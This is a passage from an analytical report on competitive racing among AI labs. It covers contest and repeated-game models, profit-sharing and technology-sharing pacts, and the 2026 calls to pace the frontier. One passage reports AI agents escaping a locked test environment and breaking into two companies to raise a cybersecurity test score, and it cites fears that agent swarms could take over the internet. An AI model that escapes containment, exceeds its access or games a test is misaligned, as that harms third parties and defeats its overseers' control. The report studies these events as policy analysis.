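The best argument for a winner-take-all outcome is that a lead may grow once AI does most AI research. In Gan's scenario, research with the same amount of compute is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. A lab covers about 4% of the range of capability in the first three months and half of it in the last three. A lab that stays exactly three months ahead therefore starts with a small advantage in capability and finishes with a very large one.

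A large lead in capability must also turn into a lasting lead in profit or power. Tan assumes it would, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else militarily and economically. Stafford and Trager (2022) are more cautious in *The IAEA Solution*. They expect AI to have tipping points, but note that an AI improving itself might soon meet steeply diminishing returns. In that case, a follower three months behind would catch up before the leader had done much with its lead.

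So far, followers have stayed close. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The gap was 8 points on that index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

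The leading firms also keep overtaking one another. The highest score on the index has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023, according to Globaia, which runs a dashboard based on Epoch's data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes performance at the frontier as converging. If each lead had made the next one easier to win, one lab would probably have pulled away by now.

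At the level of decisiveness Gan assumes, a lab four months ahead of a single rival would win the prize 57% of the time, and one seven months ahead would win 63%. Leads of this size would decide the race only if each month improved the odds of winning by much more than Gan assumes.

Gaps in time can be misleading, however. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If the follower lacks chips, the second gap could be much longer than the first. A follower can also catch up in coding while remaining behind in other areas. Comparisons of released models also miss whatever the leading firms are using privately.

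Close followers limit how much a leader can charge. Suppose a customer values the newest model at 100 and a slightly older one at 90, and several firms sell the older one at its running cost of 20. The customer will pay at most 30 for the newest model, because buying the older one would leave a gain of 70. If that cost falls to 5, the most the leader can charge falls to 15. Falling prices therefore shrink the prize even if the leader keeps its technical lead.

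This works only if customers can switch easily and older models are good enough for much of what they do. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a think-tank paper based partly on industry interviews, finds it very uncertain how much of the market such "good enough" AI will win. The share may vary by type of customer. A company that wants routine letters drafted has little reason to pay for the best model, but one looking for a new drug might pay a lot for a small improvement.

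CNAS also considers firms that earn money by using AI themselves instead of selling it. Competition between sellers would do little to limit those earnings. If a firm used a private model to build its next model sooner, neither rivals' low prices nor customers switching to rivals would remove that advantage. The case for a winner-take-all market therefore depends mostly on what firms can do with models they keep to themselves.

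The markets for chips, data centers and the most capable AI models are already concentrated. CNAS warns that they could become more so if firms buy their suppliers or customers, or if they fund companies that then buy from them, a practice called circular financing. But a concentrated market can still have three or four very profitable firms rather than a single winner. In Gan's model, large profits for every surviving lab raise the stake B, which lowers the hurdle and makes racing less attractive. A high chance that one firm will become a monopolist has the opposite effect.

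The evidence so far suggests that selling AI models is not a winner-take-all business. That should give firms less reason to race, but the same evidence shows that the leaders are close together, and contest theory predicts that evenly matched firms race hardest. The evidence also comes from years when people still did most AI research, so it may not hold once AI does most of it, which is when a lead could matter most.

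### Sharing the profits

Firms could reduce the winner's prize by agreeing in advance to share it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise to share extremely large profits from AI. The clause's effect on the race depends partly on who gets the money.

If Gan's three labs agree to split half of the prize equally among themselves, the winner gets 300 and each loser gets 150 instead of 100. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 4.5%, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to about 29, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. If the same half went to the public instead, the hurdle would fall only to about 5.8%. Sharing with rivals slows the race more because it also gives each lab more to lose in a catastrophe.

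Tan studies profit-sharing in a different model, in which two players are close to AGI and each decides whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs I. The AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability a, and causes a disaster costing each player D if it is not. The follower gets a share S of V, so the players' expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)aV − (1 − a)D − I

follower: SaV − (1 − a)D.

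The cost of disaster cancels out, which is why Tan thinks that a bigger disaster would not deter a race. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than

I/((1 − 2S)a).

With two players, 1 − 2S equals Gan's prize share, the part of the total value that depends on winning. As S approaches one half, the threshold rises without limit and the players' fear of coming second disappears.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, a is 0.6 and D is 200. If the follower gets nothing, the leader expects −30 and the follower −80. Each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the follower gets 45% of the value, the leader expects −57 and the follower −53. Now neither wants to go first, and both can wait until the AGI is safer.

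Giving the follower a small share does much less to prevent premature deployment. In this example, deployment benefits the two players jointly only if V is at least 283. With no sharing, they would deploy once V passed about 17. Giving the follower a quarter of the value raises that threshold to 33, and 40% raises it to 83. The follower would need 47% to raise it to 283. In Tan's general formula, the required share rises with the harm from a disaster, so a more dangerous technology requires a more equal split.

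Tan also proposes making a developer deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. Only the leader bears this loss, whereas a disaster hurts every player, so the deposit affects whether a developer wants to go first. In Tan's formula, the probability of losing the deposit equals the probability that the AGI is unsafe. A deposit of 50 raises the deployment threshold from 17 to 50, and adding a quarter share for the follower raises it to 100. Raising the threshold to 283 with a deposit alone would require a deposit of 400, twice each player's loss from a disaster. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

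Profit-sharing may also make it safer for rivals to monitor each other. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race early on, when each player can see that the other is far from AGI. But near the end, a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. The laggard has less reason to rush if it will share in the gains even when it loses.

Splitting the winnings equally can't remove every reason to go first. Suppose each player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. Even with an equal split, each player expects a payoff of −60 from leading and −75 from following, so it still wants to deploy first because it fears its rival's AGI more than its own. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. It grows with the severity of the disaster, so the players most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to race.

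A promise to share also has to hold after one firm has won. The winner would prefer to keep the money, and the losers could no longer threaten to race if they were too far behind. A contract that a court could enforce would help, though perhaps not against a winner as dominant as Tan imagines.

### Shares in rivals and OpenAI's promise

A firm that owns part of a rival already has a claim on the rival's profits. Suppose a firm owns a tenth of its only competitor, and the winner will earn 100. The firm gets 100 if it wins and 10 if it loses, a difference of 90. Without the stake, the difference would be 100. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, so it should lose less if Anthropic wins. The investment doesn't give Anthropic a similar reason to hold back, because Anthropic would earn nothing if Google won.

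Mutual shareholdings would affect every firm. If each of Gan's three labs owned a tenth of each of the others, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3% to about 5.9%. The labs would keep their shares whoever won, so they would not have to rely on the winner's goodwill. But the shares would only matter if a lab's leaders cared about its investments as much as its own success, and they would be worth little if the winner gained power instead of profit.

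OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to agreements in each case. OpenAI said it was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

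The status of this promise is now unclear. In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that they did not mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guided its work. The Charter page on its website still contains the original promise, with no note withdrawing it, but the company no longer presents the promise as one of its main commitments.

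Even in its original form, the promise gave rivals little to rely on. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and if it distrusted its rivals' safety work, it could always decide that none of them qualified. The promise might also have made leading more attractive, since the leader would gain OpenAI's help and lose a competitor. Its main benefit would have come after OpenAI stepped aside, when the leader could have slowed down with one fewer rival to fear.

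### Sharing technology with a laggard

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gives the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. Two states build up knowledge of AI over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and one will be transformative AI, which gives a lasting advantage to the state that finds it first. Nobody knows in advance which discovery that will be.

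Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both race from then on. This is a trigger strategy like those in oligopoly theory, and it can work even though the main prize can be won only once. The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

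The pact sometimes works only if the gap is within a certain range. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states accept it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather stop sharing. Where small advances bring little benefit, there is no upper limit on the gap, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own.

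Raising the stakes can make cooperation easier. In the same example, the loser of the race loses four times as much per round as the winner gains. If Stafford and Trager cut that loss to a quarter, the laggard would accept the pact whatever the gap between them, but the leader never would, because it has too little to fear from a race. A winner-take-all prize can therefore support restraint if the leader is afraid of losing it and has something else to offer.

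Cash payments may fail where sharing technology succeeds. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap grows with every discovery. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader stops paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting that, stops paying even earlier, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks the agreement. Cash can still work when discoveries are rare, because the payments then last a long time.

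A pact can hold without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do research in secret and is exposed only by an accident. They still find cases where it keeps to the pact because transformative AI is far off or accidents are very damaging. They also consider a leader that can hide its discoveries and so has to hand one over at fixed intervals. A run of bad luck can leave it with nothing to share, and the pact then collapses even though nobody cheated, much as a false alarm can start a price war in a cartel.

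Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first draft, by the United States and the Soviet Union, only stopped weapons from spreading. Countries that might have been able to build a bomb within a decade objected, and the final text of 1968 added a commitment to share civilian technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them.

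How much the sharing contributed is disputed. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but also that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program. Security guarantees from allies also gave many countries a reason not to build a bomb.

Among AI firms, the pact would be hardest to arrange between the leaders, because a firm just behind the frontier would have to give up a real chance of winning. A firm several months behind might accept, but the model measures gaps in discoveries, so it doesn't show how many months would be enough. The pact also has only two parties, whereas with four firms at the frontier, the leader would have to satisfy three rivals at once, and any one of them could restart the race.

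## How long the firms expect the rivalry to last

When a pact is backed by the threat of a renewed race, a firm holds back only while it has something to lose in later rounds. Restraint today therefore depends on how long the firms expect the rivalry to last and whether they know when it will end.

### A known last round

Suppose two firms know that their rivalry will last exactly 12 quarters, and each quarter is a prisoner's dilemma. In the 12th quarter, both race because neither can be punished later. In the 11th, each knows that both will race in the 12th whatever happens now. The threat of racing in the 12th therefore deters neither firm, and both race in the 11th as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

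This argument, known as backward induction, works however patient the firms are and whether the rivalry lasts 12 quarters or 1,200. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the conclusion disturbing. In many experiments with games of this kind, both players cooperate at least for a while and earn more than the theory predicts.

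### An uncertain ending

Backward induction starts from the last round, so the firms can't use it if they don't know which round that will be. If the race has a chance h of ending in a given quarter, a firm earns next quarter's profit only with probability 1 − h, so it gives that profit a weight of δ(1 − h) instead of δ. Restraint can last if this weight is at least the critical discount factor.

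A discount rate of 10% a year gives a quarterly discount factor of about 0.975. For three firms, the critical discount factor is 0.667 under price competition and 0.75 in the repeated contest. The firms can therefore sustain restraint if h is at most about 32% under price competition (1 − 0.667/0.975) and about 23% in the contest. The table also shows what happens if rivals take half a year to respond instead of a quarter.

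| Highest chance per quarter that the race ends | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition, response after a quarter | 49% | 32% | 23% |
| Repeated contest, response after a quarter | 32% | 23% | 18% |
| Price competition, response after half a year | 27% | 16% | 11% |
| Repeated contest, response after half a year | 16% | 11% | 8% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for AI. They are based on the assumption that racing does not make the rivalry end sooner or change what each firm gets when it ends. Even so, they show that even a short rivalry can support restraint. A rivalry with a 32% chance of ending each quarter lasts less than ten months on average.

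*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that players can cooperate in a finite game if their common knowledge of the number of rounds is even slightly imperfect.

But restraint can also unravel when no round is certain to be the last. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which each player earns 2 from mutual restraint, 5 from racing alone and nothing from mutual racing. The critical discount factor is 0.6. The players' actual discount factor, which can represent the chance of another round, starts near 1 and falls toward one half. Both players can foresee that they will race once it drops below 0.6 for good, so by backward induction they race from the first round. If racing alone earned 4 instead of 5, the critical discount factor would be 0.5. The actual one never falls that low, so restraint could survive.

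### When restraint survives a deadline

Firms can keep restraining even when they know which round is the last, if that round has more than one equilibrium. Suppose two firms play the prisoner's dilemma described at the start of the report for ten quarters, then play one round of the stag hunt, where each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. The firms can plan to restrain in that last round if neither has raced before, and to race otherwise. A firm would then gain 1 by racing in the tenth quarter but lose 2 in the last round, so it restrains. It has even more to lose by racing earlier.

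Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general version of this result. Under weak conditions, players in a long enough game can achieve average payoffs close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In their later paper, they treat every repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an "end-game". The result depends on whether the end-game offers a severe enough threat, not on whether the horizon is finite.

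Uncertainty about a rival's strategy can also preserve restraint. Suppose firms A and B play the same prisoner's dilemma for exactly three rounds. A thinks it more likely than not that B plays tit-for-tat, which means restraining at first and then copying A's previous move. In fact, B cares only about its own payoff. If B races in the first round, it reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, both firms race from then on, and B earns 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. If B restrains in the first round, A restrains again in the second, and B can race against it and earn 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. So B restrains at first to protect its reputation. A also restrains, because a tit-for-tat player would respond to racing by racing in the next round.

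In longer games, A needs less doubt. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any racing has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs above, their formula rules out racing until the last 19 rounds if the chance of tit-for-tat is 50%, and until the last 83 if it is 10%, at least in the equilibria that are best for the players. They point out that these limits are loose, so restraint could last much longer. But if each round lasts three months, 19 rounds take almost five years, so the proof doesn't guarantee any restraint in a shorter race.

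Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each suspect that the other would sincerely prefer mutual restraint. Restraint until near the end is then one equilibrium, and racing throughout is another. The restraint equilibrium requires both players to have this suspicion. AI executives who express concern about racing could encourage it, even if their rivals think they are probably insincere.

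### An unusually valuable quarter

So far each quarter has been worth about as much as the next, but restraint is harder when the stakes are unusually high. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies this problem for firms that see current demand before they set prices. The punishment for undercutting rivals in a boom is no larger than usual, because it depends on average future demand.

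Suppose three firms compete on price and the rivalry has a 10% chance of ending each quarter. They can maintain full restraint in a quarter worth up to about 3.6 times a normal one. In a quarter worth ten times a normal one, they have to cut prices together until no firm gains by going lower, which leaves them only about 36% of the joint profit. If AI firms had a breakthrough that made the next few months exceptionally valuable, they might similarly all speed up somewhat to reduce the temptation to cheat. An observer could mistake this for a complete breakdown of restraint.

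The evidence from other industries is mixed. In their 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner found that the real price of cement tended to fall when the American economy grew faster. They also re-examined the railroad cartel of the 1880s, which Porter had used to test the theory that price wars follow false alarms. The three years with the worst price wars, 1881, 1884 and 1885, were also the years when the railroads carried the most grain. However, low prices may have attracted some of that grain from ships on the Great Lakes. A later study of manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, but prices did move against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high profit margins, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

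### Known and uncertain endings in the laboratory

Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation theory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied participants' opportunities to build a reputation and their beliefs about whether an opponent was irrational or altruistic. The responses strongly supported the theory.

In a 2005 experiment, Pedro Dal Bó told some participants how many rounds they would play, while for others a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. People cooperated more when the ending was random, even when the games had the same expected length. They also cooperated more when the chance of continuing was higher.

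People therefore respond to how long they expect a game to last much as the theory predicts, except that when the ending is known, cooperation tends to break down late in the game rather than at the start. If restraint in an AI race followed this pattern, it would fail just as the most capable systems were arriving.

### Near and distant races in an evolutionary model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two firms racing toward "AI supremacy" in some field. The main variable is the horizon, W, which is the number of rounds that safe development takes. In the main example, the firms share a market worth 4 in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A safe firm pays 1 per round for precautions. An unsafe firm pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If customers or regulators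 catch it, it also earns nothing from the market that round.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 firms that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Some firms are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit-for-tat.

The race counts as near when the prize, spread over all the rounds, far exceeds the firms' market earnings. With 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round. Two unsafe firms split the same prize as two safe ones but finish in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round, ignoring setbacks. The two firms are jointly better off being safe only if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

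The risk has to be much higher before safety spreads by imitation. Suppose a firm is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. A safe firm gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. If no setback occurs, an unsafe firm therefore gains 4.5 times as much on average, so safety spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/4.5, or 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, firms end up unsafe even though they would all do better if they were safe. The upper threshold rises to 88% with three firms and 92% with four, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe firm.

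Conditional safety doesn't help in a near race. A conditionally safe firm that meets an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. It then matches its rival's speed but never catches up, so it loses the whole prize. This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead wins. In Gan's main example, a one-month lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by only about 8%. If small leads matter that little, a firm risks little by holding back at first to see what its rival does.

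When the end of the race is far off, firms earn most of their money from the market along the way. With a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and losing the first round hardly matters. If customers and regulators never catch unsafe firms, unconditional safety spreads only when the risk of a setback is above 64%, while conditional safety needs a risk of just 25%. Under conditional safety, a firm's threat to copy an unsafe rival provides most of the deterrence that would otherwise have to come from a regulator.

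The formulas also give a rough boundary between near and distant. If the risk of a setback is 60% and outsiders catch an unsafe firm 10% of the time, conditional safety spreads once the prize is worth less than about 3.5 per round, slightly below the 4 that the firms share in the market. Unconditional safety spreads only when the prize is worth less than about 0.5 per round. By this measure, an AI firm with large and growing revenues has a longer horizon than one that depends on a future breakthrough, even if both expect the breakthrough on the same date.

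Han and colleagues also find that in some distant races, governments should encourage firms to take more risks. That advice depends on measuring social welfare as the firms' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to the public. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the model to firms with unequal influence, and the best collective behavior still depends on the time-scale.

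In an earlier version, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), Han and colleagues warned that advertising the imminent arrival of human-level AI could speed up the race and weaken precautions. Firms that believe the race will end soon act on that belief, whether or not it is correct.

### What current forecasts imply

Public expectations for advanced AI differ by decades. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting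 record) in 2047.

These dates can't be compared directly, since OpenAI's is a company target for a narrower achievement. But suppose one firm thinks the race has an even chance of ending by March 2028, and another thinks it has an even chance of ending by 2047 or 2050. If the chance of it ending is the same every quarter, the first firm puts that chance at about 13% a quarter and the second at less than 1%.

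At less than 1%, the horizon doesn't prevent restraint in any of the cases in the table above. At 13%, restraint remains possible for up to four firms if they respond to one another within a quarter. If they take half a year, three firms could still show restraint under price competition but not in the repeated contest. So restraint is possible even on a very short timeline, but the firms have much less time to detect each other's moves.

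A target date may weaken restraint more than a constant 13% chance of an ending suggests. If the firms expect that chance to rise above 32% a quarter in early 2028 and stay there, three firms competing on price are like Benoît and Krishna's players, and restraint fails from the start. They can avoid this if they remain unsure about the date or doubt that an automated researcher would settle the contest. The lead has changed often so far, which gives them some reason to doubt that it would.

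### Investors and stock-market listings

Investors can shorten a firm's horizon even if the race is long. A firm that must soon raise money has to show progress first, and it could drop out of the race early if it fails to raise the money. Executives may also expect to lose their jobs if the firm falls behind. Such pressure on even one firm can lead the others to abandon restraint.

Impatience for profits alone has a fairly modest effect, however, and threatens restraint less than the belief that the race will soon be over. If investors made three firms discount profits at 50% a year instead of 10%, the highest quarterly chance of the race ending that restraint could survive would fall from 32% to 26% under price competition, and from 23% to 17% in the repeated contest.

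A stock-market listing could encourage either racing or restraint. Shareholders who watch quarterly results may punish a firm for delaying a product. But a share price also reflects profits that investors expect many years ahead, so it could fall if racing made a disaster more likely. Shareholders' influence also depends on their power over management. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026). A trust elects most of the board, and the co-founders hold a majority of the votes on almost everything else. The trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly. The structure protects managers from being voted out, but they may still care about the share price if they need to raise money or pay staff in shares.

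Tan notes that several prominent safety researchers left leading labs in 2024, citing concerns that commercial deployment schedules were taking priority over safety. This is some evidence of commercial pressure on safety work, but it doesn't show whether the pressure came from investors, customers or rivals.

### When the end is dangerous as well as near

Firms that expect powerful AI soon may also expect it to be dangerous, which gives them a reason to slow down. Suppose three firms compete on price and the race has a 40% chance of ending each quarter. A firm that races alone for one quarter gains two quarters' worth of its normal profit, while the punishment costs it only 1.4 quarters' worth on average, so it would race if there were no danger.

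Suppose that this quarter of racing also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that destroys every firm. The firm will hold back if the business it expects to own after the race is worth at least 59 quarters of its current profit. If racing adds five points, 12 quarters are enough. A firm that expects an enormous market for advanced AI has a lot to lose, and if that market will arrive soon, even impatient investors should care about losing it.

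The example assumes that racing doesn't win the firm a larger share of that later market. If it does, the gain may outweigh the danger, as in the models of Gan and Tan. Han and colleagues also tested a case in which a setback at an unsafe firm destroys its safe rival's earnings. This didn't change the thresholds for a near race. In a distant race where outsiders never catch unsafe firms, the risk had to reach 50%, rather than 25%, for conditional safety to spread, because a safe firm no longer escaped its rival's disaster.

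The case for restraint is stronger if a firm can see when its rival stops and respond to it. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, competition can push two firms as far as 3.5 time units if the hazard starts at 0.2. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, that ceiling falls to 1.7 if the hazard starts at 0.4, and to zero if it starts at 0.8. Backward induction supports restraint because a firm at the ceiling knows that if it stops, its rival will too.

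A dangerous final stage can also prevent the unraveling that a deadline would otherwise cause. If the hazard is high enough to make that stage a stag hunt, it has two equilibria, and firms can use the threat of racing there to discourage racing earlier, as in Benoit and Krishna's theorem. But this works only if they expect to hold back in the final stage as long as nobody has raced before it. If each firm expects the others to race in the final stage regardless, holding back earlier won't get it a better outcome there.

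## The 2026 calls for a common slowdown and the limits set by antitrust law

Firms that expect one another to race can try to change those expectations by talking. The leading AI firms began to do this in 2026, mostly in public. Within days of their clearest statements, a lawsuit accused four of them of making an illegal agreement.

### From an employees' letter to the September essay

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that firms might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities.

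A week after the disclosure, employees of several frontier firms published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi reproduces most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's endorsement, which thezvi also quotes, was just as conditional, saying the company expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future".

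In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he feared that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He wanted firms to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want firms to stop training models.

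His plan had three steps. First, each firm would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Second, firms in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

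*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival firms endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI and calls it SpaceXAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but this time he wrote, "Dario is right". Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. At Davos in January, he had said a pause by one company or one country would be no use.

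These statements committed the firms to little. None of the endorsements set a speed, a date or a way to measure either, and Berkowitz wondered whether the firms even agreed on what "slow" meant. Such statements can still help in a stag hunt, but laboratory groups that managed to cooperate by exchanging messages usually settled on a specific number, which the AI firms had not done.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring capability with a single index, ideally one that includes private tests that firms can't easily game. It also proposes letting firms automate their research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. A rival could check compliance with such a rule much more easily than with a promise to be prudent.

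Amodei's position also made his motives hard to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to list its shares and telling people that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. If all the firms slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so Anthropic's support for a common slowdown is weaker evidence of concern about safety than a slowdown that gave up its lead would be. The warning may still be sincere, and Karpf was willing to suppose that it was.

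### The White House accord and the November plan

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

- The firm monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
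- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the firm fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The firms also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed. It also names no auditors and has no legal force, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

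An accord of this kind could make each model safer without slowing anyone down, and in Gan's analysis it leaves the incentive to race as strong as before. The accord also does little to help rivals monitor each other. The auditors examine a firm's controls and report to its own board, so rivals would not learn from them whether the firm had changed pace. The regular meetings might help more, since they let the firms discuss what they expect of one another.

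The firms have at least set deadlines. They agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and chose January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for binding legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

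The speed limit would make a firm wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is at most about a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require, and about a twentieth of the nine months the AI Futures Project suggests. The difference fits what the racing models predict for a firm that is willing to slow down with its rivals but would lose too much by slowing down nearly as much alone.

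*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to be more open to AI legislation, though the White House might resist it.

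David Sacks, a former Trump official who still advises the president, accused the firms of seeking regulatory capture, or rules that would serve their own interests. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Axios reported in December that he had used the same phrase about the November plan.

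Rules can protect established firms, because a large company can afford auditors that a newcomer can't. But a rule that applies only to the most advanced models mainly burdens the firms asking for it, at least until a newcomer reaches the frontier. Sacks's test is also too strict, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a firm that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may refuse to do it alone. Its failure to slow down therefore doesn't show that it was lying about wanting a law.

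### What the firms did from September to December

The firms kept releasing models. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models in October, and Artificial Analysis tested new Gemini 4 models from Google the same month. By the end of November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI its GPT-6.2 models. In the month when Altman endorsed pacing, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei had warned in his essay about this use of AI to speed up AI research.

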